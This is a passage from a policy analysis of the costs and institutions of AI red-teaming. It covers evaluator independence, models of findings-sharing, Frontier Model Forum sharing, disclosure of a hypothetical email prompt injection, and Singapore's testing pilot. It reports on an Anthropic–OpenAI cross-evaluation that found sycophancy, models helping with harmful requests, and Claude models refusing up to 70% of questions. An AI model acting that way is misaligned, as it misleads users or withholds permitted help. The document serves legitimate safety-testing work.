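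The point about authority is hard to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't stop a launch. The evidence on social ties is more mixed. METR has reported new vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which an evaluator that only wanted to please them would have had reason to play down. But the companies had invited METR to look for these flaws and could fix them. Concluding that a company should delay its most important model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

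Rules on financial interests can lower the risk. Apollo Research doesn't let anyone with a financial interest in an organisation evaluate it, and Anthropic says that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in it. Neither rule covers friendships or stops companies from choosing who evaluates them.

Publication rights determine how much outsiders benefit from an evaluator's independence. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a short summary. METR and Redwood could not even disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo's publication terms are better, since OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo publishes in support of its conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

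A further condition is that Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits the report. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means that the claims hardest to prove from documents depend on OpenAI's cooperation, even when they might embarrass it.

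Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, since an evaluator that works for several developers learns secrets their rivals would like to have. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Keeping evaluators' work on company devices, as OpenAI did, reduces the risk of leaks without limiting what evaluators can publish. Any budget for embedded evaluation should include the evaluator's security.

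### Who pays the evaluators

Money from the developer is the most obvious threat to independence, and METR has mostly avoided it. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of leading ones. Its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and AISI, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. However, it makes significant use of free tokens from developers, which would otherwise be one of its larger costs if it ran long tests on expensive models. A developer could make METR's work harder by no longer providing them.

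In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. These are promises that may cover several years, but the sum would pay for 355,000 hours at the retailer's rate, or about 220 people for a year. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money. Another grant to METR might therefore add little testing in the short term, while the same money could help a less established evaluator or pay experienced people to train others.

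Commercial arrangements can give a company useful help without giving the public an independent judgement. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main readers of its work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Readers should treat Goodfire's results more like an internal team's than an auditor's.

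If grants can't pay for all the evaluators that developers need, the developers will have to pay for some of them. They could pay through a common fund, with somebody else choosing the evaluators and setting the fees before anyone knows the results. An evaluator could then lose access to one company without losing its income. Until such a fund exists, a donor could give grants only if each access agreement is published, including who can end it and who chooses the staff that evaluators interview.

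## What developers can share

A developer that has paid for a red-team exercise often has results its rivals could use, because models built in similar ways tend to fail in similar ways. How much it can safely share depends on the type of material.

| What is shared | Who gains most | What it reveals about the sharer | Danger of publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as how to plan a test or check a grader | Every team, especially new ones | Little | Low, except for methods of generating attacks |
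| Test sets | Developers of similar models, and buyers who compare them | Which harms it tests for and which it neglects | Developers may train on the questions, and some questions could teach an attacker |
| Test environments | Teams that test agents | Possibly how its own systems work | Models may learn to recognise them, and any real software flaws inside would help attackers |
| Categories of failure | Anyone writing a threat model | That its own models have probably failed this way | Low without working examples |
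| Specific findings | Developers whose models have the same weakness | A fault in a current product | High until everyone affected has a fix |
| Incident reports | Developers, deployers, regulators and the public | Mistakes by its staff as well as its models | Depends on the technical detail |

Developers can publish most methods and categories of failure at little risk. They should usually share specific findings privately with the affected developers, because those findings are the most useful to both rivals and attackers.

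Deciding whether to share test sets is harder. Outsiders can't check a private set, but a published one stops measuring safety once developers train on it. A developer could publish half of its questions and keep the rest private. If a later model handles 98% of the published questions safely but only 85% of similar private ones, publication has probably made the first half unreliable as a test.

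### Why each developer would rather wait

Even when sharing is safe, a developer may prefer to let another developer pay for the testing. Suppose developers A and B have similar models. A test costs $100,000, and its finding is worth $150,000 to the developer that runs it. The finding applies to the other developer's model 60% of the time, so it is worth $90,000 to that developer on average. If both run the test, they find the same weakness. These figures are invented, like those in this section's other examples.

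| A's gain, then B's gain | B tests | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A tests and shares | 50, 50 | 50, 90 |
| A waits | 90, 50 | 0, 0 |

Each developer does best if the other runs the test. If both wait, both get nothing, so a developer should run the test itself if it is certain its rival will wait, but neither can be certain what the other will do.

If A thinks B will test with probability q, waiting is worth 90q to A and testing is worth 50. A should therefore wait if q is above 5/9, or about 56%. If each developer tests with that probability, neither can do better by changing its behaviour. There is then a 20% chance that neither tests and a 31% chance that both pay for the same finding. Together they gain 100 on average, compared with 140 if they had agreed that only one of them would test.

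The problem gets worse with more developers. With six, the finding is worth 600 in total, but by the same reasoning each developer tests only 15% of the time, and the chance that nobody tests rises to 38%.

Splitting the cost can remove the reason to wait. If B pays 20 of the 100 that A's test costs, both gain 70 and neither minds who runs the test. With an even split, A would gain 100 and B would gain 40, so each would want its own model tested. They could still split costs evenly if they took turns, because each would then gain an average of 70 per test.

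Cost-sharing matters most for tests that no developer would buy alone. Suppose a test costs 200, and its finding is worth 150 to developer A and 90 to developer B. A would lose 50 by paying for the test alone, and B would lose more. If A paid 130 and B paid 70, each would gain 20. At any price between 150 and 240, the test will go ahead only if they share the cost.

So far A has shared its finding without being asked. But A gains 50 whether or not it tells B, so if sharing costs even 5 in lawyers' time, A does better by keeping quiet. B's payment of 20 would solve this too, but A and B would have to agree on it before the test. B can't judge what a finding is worth until it has seen it, and by then it has no reason to pay.

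### What happens when firms share security information

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analysed a similar problem for two firms that want to prevent break-ins. Each firm decides how much to spend on security, and part of its spending also protects the other firm if they share what they learn. In the simplest version of the model, firm 1 spends:

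x₁ = x₁* − θ₂x₂

where:

- x₁ is what firm 1 spends, and x₁* is what it would spend if nobody shared.
- x₂ is what firm 2 spends, and θ₂ is the portion of its security information that it shares.

Suppose two firms would each spend $100,000 alone, and an outside body makes them share 60% of what they learn. Each then spends $62,500 and receives $37,500 worth of protection from the other. Both are as secure as they would have been alone, and each saves $37,500.

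In more general versions, sharing always lowers a firm's total expected costs but can make it either more or less secure. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its spending by 8% and its chance of a break-in rises by 4%. The firm still gains because it saves more than the added risk is expected to cost it, but customers whose data it holds would get none of the saving. The same could happen with AI, so anyone who funds a sharing scheme should check that members don't use it as a reason to test less.

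Gordon and colleagues conclude that the firms will share nothing when they can choose how much to share. The more firm 1 tells firm 2, the less firm 2 needs to spend on its own security, and the less firm 1 can learn from it in return.

The model may be too pessimistic about AI developers, because its firms choose how much to share only once. Developers release new AI models every few months and can stop helping a rival that gives nothing back. The model is too optimistic in another way, because its firms never profit from a rival's break-in. A developer might well win customers after a competitor's AI model failed in public.

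The limited evidence at the time fitted the theory. From 1998 the US government encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where companies could tell each other about attacks. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of respondents said their company notified an ISAC after a security incident, and about 48% said it notified nobody.

The proposed remedy would make each firm care about the other's losses. The sharing body would charge each firm for whatever the other lost in break-ins, and pay it a fixed sum equal to the losses the other would be expected to have if both firms spent and shared the ideal amounts. If they did, the charges and payments would cancel out on average. To set the payments, the body would need to know what each firm could lose and how much that firm's spending reduced the risk. Nobody can estimate these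 well for AI, so simpler incentives, such as subsidies for firms that share more, are probably more practical.

### From a proposal to an agreement

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed a community of AI red-teamers from different organisations, focused on a well-defined part of AI that mattered to several of them. Members would publish good practice, study cases together and recommend changes to developers outside the group. Sharing the cost would give smaller organisations access to a better red team than they could afford alone.

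Brundage and colleagues recognised that a shared approach could give everyone the same blind spots. Suppose five teams each have a 30% chance of finding a weakness. If they work independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will find it. If they all use the same method, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance is still 30%. Developers should therefore be more willing to share findings than to standardise how they search for them.

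The proposal left open how wide the community's scope should be and how it would handle confidential information. Brundage and colleagues expected the most competitive fields, such as self-driving cars, to be both the most tempting and the most difficult places to start.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, later answered both questions narrowly. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, as described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

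- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data.
- Threats, such as who is trying to steal or manipulate a model, and how.
- Worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the ability to act autonomously.

The agreement is about large-scale risks, so a model that gives bad advice about a smoking heater would fall outside it. It also covers few companies. In June 2026 the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers of widely used open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, are not on the list.

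Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum has also used its information-sharing agreement to develop test data and guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. It wants to distribute some resources that are too sensitive to publish, and plans to try sharing with leading developers that aren't members.

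Much less is known about what this has achieved. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) credits the first year with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no examples or numbers. Without describing any attacks, the Forum could publish how many findings members sent, how many of them affected another member's model and how long the fixes took. The second figure would be especially useful because it would replace the invented 60% in the game.

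Outsiders also can't tell whether members have to contribute. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement wasn't public, so outsiders couldn't check whether or how anyone would enforce it.

A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models' abilities. Such sharing would make economic sense, because each company loses money when others copy its models. The companies have less reason to cooperate on failures that mainly hurt the public.

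### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. They accessed the models through the ordinary developer APIs, but each company relaxed some of its external filters so that the other's tests could run.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. An AI agent held thousands of long, simulated conversations with four OpenAI models, a Claude model scored the results, and the researchers reviewed some by hand. They found no model from either company to be severely misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most tests, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help with clearly harmful requests. Every model except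 o3 showed some sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They followed a developer's instructions better than the other models tested when a user tried to override them, but they were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests designed to provoke false statements, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided many errors but made them less useful.

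Neither set of results is a fair ranking. Each company knew its own models better and had more access to them. Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's o3-pro, which didn't work with its tools. Its scores also depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Bowman and colleagues therefore consider clear differences between models meaningful, but not the scores themselves.

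The exercise probably helped the companies' testing more than it helped any particular model. Bowman and colleagues report that the exercise taught Anthropic about limitations in its models and improved its tools. OpenAI found that Anthropic's results mostly confirmed priorities it already had, though some of the scenarios were new to it. OpenAI reported improvements in GPT-5 on several of the same problems, but it had released GPT-5 before the results came out. Neither company identifies a fix that came from the other's tests.

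The exchange still avoided much of the waiting problem. Each company had already built its tests, so the extra work was mainly running them and reading the results. Each also gave and received at about the same time, so neither could take the benefit and then back out. They compared results before publication to catch misunderstandings, but did not have to hand over their internal tools.

Such exchanges depend on the companies staying on good terms. *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use, though both companies said the two were unrelated. A written agreement could protect safety testing from commercial disputes by giving it a separate account and its own terms.

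### From a private report to publication

Everyone who can fix a specific flaw needs to hear about it before attackers do. Computer security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's maker privately and usually gives it a fixed period to respond before going public. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that AI had no comparable norms.

Suppose the heater retailer's security tester finds that a certain kind of instruction hidden in an email gets past the rented model's safeguards, and reports this to the developer. An outside tester would first want a safe harbour, which is a promise from the developer not to sue or ban them.

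The developer then triages the attack by repeating it, judging how serious it is and working out where the fault lies. If the attack works only because the retailer gave its assistant too much access, the retailer has to fix the problem. If the attack works on the bare model, every deployer of that model may be at risk, and other developers may be too.

Telling the other affected developers about an attack is the step with the greatest conflict of interest. Suppose the attack affects six developers and each needs 30 days to fix it. Attackers have a 1% chance each day of discovering it independently, and each of the five other developers has a 2% chance of leaking it while working on a fix.

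| When the other five are told | Risk to the first developer before its fix | Risk to the others before theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 33% | 33% |
| After the first developer's fix | 26% | 51% |

Waiting to notify other developers lowers the first developer's risk by seven percentage points and raises everyone else's by about 18. A developer that considers only its own product will wait, so the rules should set a deadline for notifying the others or give the job to a neutral body. The Frontier Model Forum did something like this when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, helping to notify researchers at other member companies.

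Fixing a model may take much longer than fixing ordinary software. The developer might add a filter within days, but retraining can take months. Brundage and colleagues suggest that different kinds of flaws may need different procedures, depending on how easily developers can fix them and how much harm they could do. They also point out that a warning can be valuable without a fix, since users can then avoid relying on the model in the situations where the flaw appears. The retailer, for example, could stop its assistant from reading forwarded emails.

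After a retest, the developer and the tester can publish the category of failure, the versions affected and the fix, but leave out the messages that caused it. Other red teams would learn what to look for, and anyone still using an unprotected model would be in less danger than if the messages were published. The tester also needs a date after which it can warn the public if the developer never responds, because otherwise developers could bury findings by not replying.

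### Legal and practical obstacles

Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness in the expert survey for *AI Security Priorities*. Gekker and colleagues argue that people already know such sharing matters, and that the main problem is a lack of institutions and technical systems for it. They recommend an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, which would collect reports, coordinate responses and deal with governments. They say the Frontier Model Forum does part of this job, but see gaps in its membership, depth on security and day-to-day sharing.

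Competition law is one obstacle, because it limits what rivals can tell each other. Brundage and colleagues warn that exchanging commercially sensitive material, such as research plans, could raise legal concerns. A red-team report on an unreleased model might contain such material. They propose writing down what members can and can't share. The Forum's agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. They can use it to improve safeguards or plan red-team exercises, for instance, but not to develop a better product in general. An agreement among rivals to delay their releases until everyone had a fix would be legally riskier, because it would directly affect what customers could buy.

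Trade secrets are harder to protect, since a useful finding often reveals how a system works. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party could collect incidents under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names. This works better with 600 companies than with six, because members of a small group could often guess whose model had failed. Combining several incidents into one report would hide the source better but take longer. Gekker and colleagues point out that a weakness found today may be irrelevant within months, so a delayed report can lose much of its value. One compromise is to immediately warn the few engineers who need the information and send everyone else a combined report later.

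Companies also worry about liability, because a shared finding is evidence that they knew about a problem. Gekker and colleagues propose legal protection for organisations that report in good faith. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme triggers legal duties to report incidents. That is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report. A fair rule would make the duty depend on what happened, so that discussing an incident with other developers would neither create a duty to report it nor remove one.

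Even companies willing to share reports may not understand each other's. If one of a model's ten replies in a conversation is harmful, a developer that counts replies might record a failure rate of 10%, while one that counts conversations might record 100%. Gekker and colleagues think nearly all their other proposals depend on a shared classification of incidents. They would extend existing security standards, such as MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' methods) and STIX/TAXII (a format and system for exchanging threat information). Companies could then use AI reports in the security software they already have.

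To discourage members from leaving the work to others, Gekker and colleagues suggest membership fees, expected contributions and rules that tie access to reporting. A flat fee would help fund the ISAC, but it wouldn't stop a member from waiting for others to test, because the member would pay the same either way. Tying access to contributions would be more effective, as long as the ISAC judged their quality. If it only counted them, members could submit trivial findings and keep the important ones to themselves. The ISAC could also use the fees to pay members for findings that others confirm. These payments would work like B's payment of 20 to A.

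A funder could use public cases to start a shared classification and a collection of past incidents without waiting for rival developers to agree. Both would be useful even if the companies never signed anything.

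## Why small organisations pay more, and what lowers the cost

Schemes for sharing findings mostly help developers that have findings to trade. A small organisation rarely has any, so it pays for its own preparation and spreads the cost over very few systems.

Preparation made up $40,000 of the $93,750 bill for the heater retailer's larger exercise. A company with 20 similar systems could reuse one threat model and one test environment for all of them. Each system's share of the preparation cost would be $2,000, and testing it would cost $55,750 in total, about 41% less than the retailer pays. The worked examples in this section again use invented figures.

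| Similar systems | Fixed cost for each | Total cost for each | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $93,750 | – |
| 2 | $20,000 | $73,750 | 21% |
| 5 | $8,000 | $61,750 | 34% |
| 20 | $2,000 | $55,750 | 41% |
| 100 | $400 | $54,150 | 42% |

Sharing preparation across five systems achieves 80% of the largest possible saving, so five small retailers could prepare together without finding another 15. Their systems would need to be alike, though. If only 60% of the preparation carried over from one system to the next, a group of 20 would each pay $70,950, a saving of 24%.

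Fixed costs take up an even larger share of the bill when an organisation needs less testing. If the retailer halved its expert hours, attempts and retests, it would still pay $66,875, and preparation's share of the bill would rise from 43% to 60%.

### What money alone does not fix

**Small developers** own their models, so they can inspect and retrain them. But they have to consider everything their customers might do with a model, often without a red team. Gillespie and colleagues expect many of them to turn to the small specialist firms that now sell red-teaming. Small developers also don't have access to whatever the six members of the Frontier Model Forum share with each other. A grant would solve part of the problem, but slowly, because experienced testers are scarce.

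**Small deployers** usually rent a model, so they can't see how it works inside or repair it. A supplier may not hurry to help a customer who spends $100 a month. Many small deployers also have nobody who can tell a good test report from a bad one.

Even specialists publish mistakes that a small organisation could miss. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on a testing scheme in Singapore, includes a guest article by a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI. According to the article, catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. But 10,000 random prompts would miss such a failure 37% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. A buyer who knew the rule of three would notice the error, but a five-person company might well pay for the 10,000 prompts and believe it was safe.

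**Independent researchers and civil-society groups** may know as much as any vendor, but they test products that belong to someone else. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. They knew of suspended accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found a plagiarism problem in its image generator. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Researchers who find a flaw still depend on the developer to fix it.

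### Free tools and ready-made test sets

Free tools such as PyRIT and garak remove licence fees and a lot of programming. But even if running and grading all 10,000 of the retailer's attempts were free, it would save only $3,750, including retests, or 4% of the bill.

Ready-made test sets work best for harms that are much the same everywhere, such as abusive language. No public test set contains questions about the retailer's own heaters. In the Singapore pilot, only five of the 17 tests used standard benchmarks, and in 13 the testers had trouble finding or producing suitable test data.

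Some of the pilot's testers found cheap ways to fill this gap. Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document that a road-safety chatbot relied on. Resaro started with 100 ordinary queries for an anti-money-laundering assistant, then removed some values and added errors to the numbers. A small deployer could do something similar in a few days with its own manuals and customer emails.

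Someone who knows the business would still have to say which mistakes matter. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a standard score that treats all the main facts in a medical summary as equally important. A colonoscopy summary could score well but still be useless because it left out the number of polyps.

One objection to cheap testing is that it makes people too confident. Suppose an assistant has a 20% chance of a failure that would cost $100,000, an expected loss of $20,000. A cheap test and a few fixes lower the chance to 15%. Reassured, the managers let the assistant issue refunds as well, which doubles the cost of a failure to $200,000. The expected loss is now $30,000, which is $10,000 more than before the test.

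This is a good reason to decide a system's permissions before the results arrive, and to list everything untested on the first page of the report. It is a weaker reason to skip cheap testing altogether, because managers who have tested nothing can be just as confident.

### Relying on a supplier's tests

A deployer can also use its model supplier's test results. Suppose a quarter of the retailer's 200 expert hours would have been spent on questions the supplier had already answered, such as whether the model on its own writes hate speech. Skipping those questions would save $12,500, including retests, or 13% of the bill.

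The supplier's test results cover fewer of the risks once a deployer connects the model to tools and data. Suppose the supplier reports that 1% of instructions hidden in emails get past the model's safeguards. The worst outcome in the supplier's test might be a silly reply, but the retailer's assistant could have revealed customers' addresses before anyone restricted its access to orders. At the same 1% rate, 600 malicious emails could have caused six leaks.

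The failure rate can change too. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* reports that the same model could pass tests for false statements in one system and fail them in another, depending on the subject and how the prompts were structured. Resaro sells tests of complete systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Microsoft's red team reached a similar conclusion from its work on the company's own products.

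Small developers have a larger gap in testing to fill when they train someone else's model further. Longpre and colleagues cite several studies in which further training removed a model's safeguards. The original developer's test results may then be of very little use for judging the altered model.

A deployer can find which of its additions has failed by testing at several points inside the system. For example, Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarise medical reports and recommend follow-up checks. Its tester, Softserve, compared the facts the model extracted with an expert-approved version. It then worked out which recommendation those facts implied under the medical guidelines. Both checks used ordinary scripts instead of a second AI model, though they took extra effort to set up.

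Before relying on a supplier's report, a deployer should ask which version of the model it covers, which filters were on, which languages the testers used and whether customers will hear about changes. If the supplier won't answer, the deployer should plan as if the report didn't exist.

### What Singapore's pilot did for its participants

A public body can lower the price of testing by finding testers, writing guidance or paying part of the bill. The Global AI Assurance Pilot is a well-documented attempt. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, launched it in February 2025 and matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. The firms tested complete applications that were live or intended to go live. The foundation asked how the testers had worked and what they had learnt, but did not ask to see the results.

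Many of the tests took the two sides a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. At $200 an hour, that would cost $10,000 to $20,000, far less than the retailer's $93,750, but the tests were also much smaller. Much of the time was spent deciding what to test, and most testers then tried only a few hundred cases. Even if 300 random cases produced no failures, by the rule of three there could still be up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. Only seven of the 17 tests included adversarial red-teaming.

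CheckMate, a group of volunteers who run a WhatsApp service that checks suspicious messages for scams and false claims, was the participant most like a small deployer. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025), the British testing company Advai spent six hours connecting to the system, 115 on human evaluation and 16 on partly automated tests. At the retailer's rate, those 137 hours would cost $27,400. CheckMate's volunteers also spent significant time working out their main risks and giving Advai access without disrupting the live service, but nobody recorded those hours.

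Shared preparation would probably have saved CheckMate less than it would save the retailer. Even if 20 similar groups had split the 22 hours of connection and automation work equally, each would still have needed about 116 hours from a tester, only 15% less. The largest item was human judgement about one unusual service. Advai ran 450 prompts from existing test sets and internal examples, but these were a weak guide to how well the service would hold up.

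CheckMate resisted many kinds of attack, which the case study attributes largely to its design. The service handles one message at a time, accepts and produces a narrow range of content, and reviews inputs and outputs separately. A small organisation can copy such limits cheaply, which leaves it less to test.

The pilot is weak evidence about what small organisations in general would gain, because its other participants included a multinational bank, an airport and a high-tech manufacturer. Some testers worried about revealing their methods, so a small firm can't reproduce every test from the published case studies.

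### From pilot to permanent service

The pilot became a permanent scheme in July 2025, but ordinary small firms can't count on it for cheap testing. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says that the foundation provides guidance and introductions for free, but testers may charge for their work. At launch, the foundation was still "working towards" covering part of those fees. An application must also add something new to the foundation's knowledge, such as an industry or a type of risk that the pilot didn't cover.

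That rule makes sense for research, but it could exclude every retailer with an ordinary chatbot after the first one, and shared preparation saves the most on these systems. If 20 retailers each needed the same $40,000 of preparation, a funder could pay for it once and save them $800,000 in total. The funder could ask for one threat model, a reusable test copy, a set of questions and a standard contract, and leave each retailer to pay for its own testing and fixes.

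The scheme is also small. Md Nur reports in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them* that it had tested 30 applications by May 2026, including the original 17. Participants have to complete the tests and a case study within three months.

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said that deployers naturally ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" The foundation's new accreditation programme will assess testing firms' technical skill, finances and readiness to do the work, with no application or accreditation fees. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) adds that technical testing services are in short supply, so accreditation might let the first firms that receive it raise their prices.

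Even an accredited firm can write a poor report, so a small buyer should try to reproduce ten of the findings itself. If it can't reproduce most of them, it should ask the firm why before paying the last instalment.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs a narrower service for firms that are ready to use AI in financial markets. They get help from FCA staff and from Advai. A regulator can tell firms which harms it cares about, and this saves time on the threat model. However, some firms may hesitate to show their regulator a system that fails.

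### Credits and deeper access

Free or discounted model use helps some organisations far more than others. Credits covering every automated attempt, including retests, would save the retailer $1,250 on testing its chatbot, or about 1% of the bill. They would save $23,000, or 20%, on the agent version, where each attempt costs $1.84. Credits may be worth even more to a volunteer group, whose largest cash expense could be model use.

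Credits don't let outside researchers see what happens inside the system. Longpre and colleagues note that an outsider who gets a refusal may not know whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the request. Researchers often also need a version that won't change during the study, or access to the model as it was before safety training. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) proposes special research connections that would let outsiders train a model further or compare related models, with security to prevent leaks.

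Companies that offer such access usually choose who gets it. Longpre et al. report that colleagues they spoke to informally had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and that outsiders might never hear back. They acknowledge that the sample is imperfect because it leaves out people who had already decided not to do such research. Their review of company policies dates from early 2024, so individual companies may have changed their policies since.

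A critic who relies on a developer's credits can also lose them, and METR runs this risk with its free tokens. Ee and colleagues suggest avoiding it through public funding or publicly provided computing. This would work well for open-weight models, which researchers can run themselves. For a closed model, public money could pay for access, but the developer would still control the account.

### Safe harbours

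Longpre and colleagues want developers to make two promises to people who test released models in good faith. The first is a legal safe harbour, meaning the developer would not sue testers who follow published rules on privacy, on reporting flaws and on how long to wait before going public. US law gives companies grounds to sue over unauthorised access to a computer or attempts to get around technical protections.

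The dispute over this promise is about who decides what counts as good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, which left researchers with little protection if a finding embarrassed the company. Longpre and colleagues propose judging researchers afterwards by their conduct, in court if necessary. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to model safety research after reading an early draft of their proposal.

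A company's promise can't protect researchers from criminal charges. In some places, producing certain images with a model is illegal whatever the purpose, so only a government can make such tests legally safe.

The second promise, a technical safe harbour, is that the company won't suspend researchers' accounts for testing. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers and give them access keys that the company could trace. A similar arrangement has worked for research on Meta's social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. A company that wants to approve researchers itself could publish its criteria, answer applications within a fixed time and let researchers appeal to an independent reviewer.

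Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection would not shield attackers, because it covers only people who keep to the rules, and criminals would face the same penalties as before. For lawsuits, this is a convincing answer to the possible objection that anything which makes testing easier also helps attackers. The present rules may deter university researchers, who have careers to protect, more than criminals using false names, who probably never worried about breaking the terms of service.

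The answer is less convincing for suspensions. An account that the company has agreed not to suspend would be valuable to an attacker, and reviewing how the holder used it could be too late if the subject is biological weapons. Traceable keys reduce the danger but depend on universities checking applicants properly. A sensible compromise would be to make approval easy for research on bias, privacy or bad advice, and to vet applicants individually for the few subjects where a single answer could do great harm.

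Free attack tools can also help attackers, who do use what defenders publish. But most of these tools are already public, so withholding help from small defenders would mainly put them at a greater disadvantage.

Deployers also need to read their supplier's terms, because automated tests send many harmful-looking requests to the rented model. If the supplier suspends the account, the live product could go offline along with the test. A small deployer should get written permission and run its tests from a separate account.

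### Subsidised training

Training helps most with the judgement that small organisations can't buy. An employee who can write a threat model and check a confidence claim would make every other remedy more useful, because someone has to choose free tools, question suppliers and read vendors' reports.

Buying and checking tests doesn't require a professional red-teamer. In a company of five, a five-week technical course would take one employee away for about a tenth of the year, and most of it would cover things a deployer never does. A two-day course on buying and checking tests would suit more companies. A public funder could pay for the employee's time as well as the fee, since the lost days may cost a small firm more than the course.

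Training leaves the other barriers in place. The employee still can't retrain the supplier's model, and might soon take a better job elsewhere.

### How the law divides the burden

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to do adversarial testing. It presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Longpre and colleagues note that these providers must include a detailed description of the testing in their technical documentation. The threshold applies to the model, so a small company that trained one above it would not be exempt.

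The Act also gives small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out a system under supervision, mostly free of charge. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show how they comply, allows simpler procedures for smaller companies.

Illinois SB 315 also sets its requirements by company size, with annual audits from 2028 for large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue. Neither the European testing duty nor the Illinois audit would apply to the heater retailer, although the EU has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

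Customers can require red-teaming even when the law does not. In 2023 the US government proposed that federal agencies consider requiring outside red-teaming in their contracts for generative AI. If an agency did require it, a five-person supplier would have to pay for it or lose the contract.

One argument for exempting small firms is that audits have fixed costs. If an audit costs $1 million regardless of company size, it takes up 0.2% of a developer's revenue when that revenue is $500 million, but 20% when it is $5 million. The smaller developer might give up, leaving customers with fewer suppliers. Auditors are also scarce, and an hour spent on a model with 100 million users will probably prevent more harm than an hour on one with 1,000.

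But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A developer with billions in investment and no product has no revenue. AISI found that a freely downloadable model matched a leading one on cyber tasks within five months, so a very small company could adapt a capable model and sell it to anyone. Small deployers can also do harm with weak models. For example, a five-person company's hiring tool might wrongly reject thousands of people. Exemptions also give a growing company a reason to stay just below the limit.

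The stronger rule would base the duty to be audited on what a model can do and how people use it, and base financial help on the developer's size. If a government capped each developer's share at 0.2% of its revenue, a developer with $5 million in revenue would pay $10,000 of a $1 million audit and the public would pay $990,000. The public could afford that for ten developers a year but not for 1,000, so the capability threshold would have to be high. Basing the duty on a revenue limit is easier to enforce, and it is defensible while there are so few auditors, as long as legislators plan to replace it.

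### A $20,000 plan for five people

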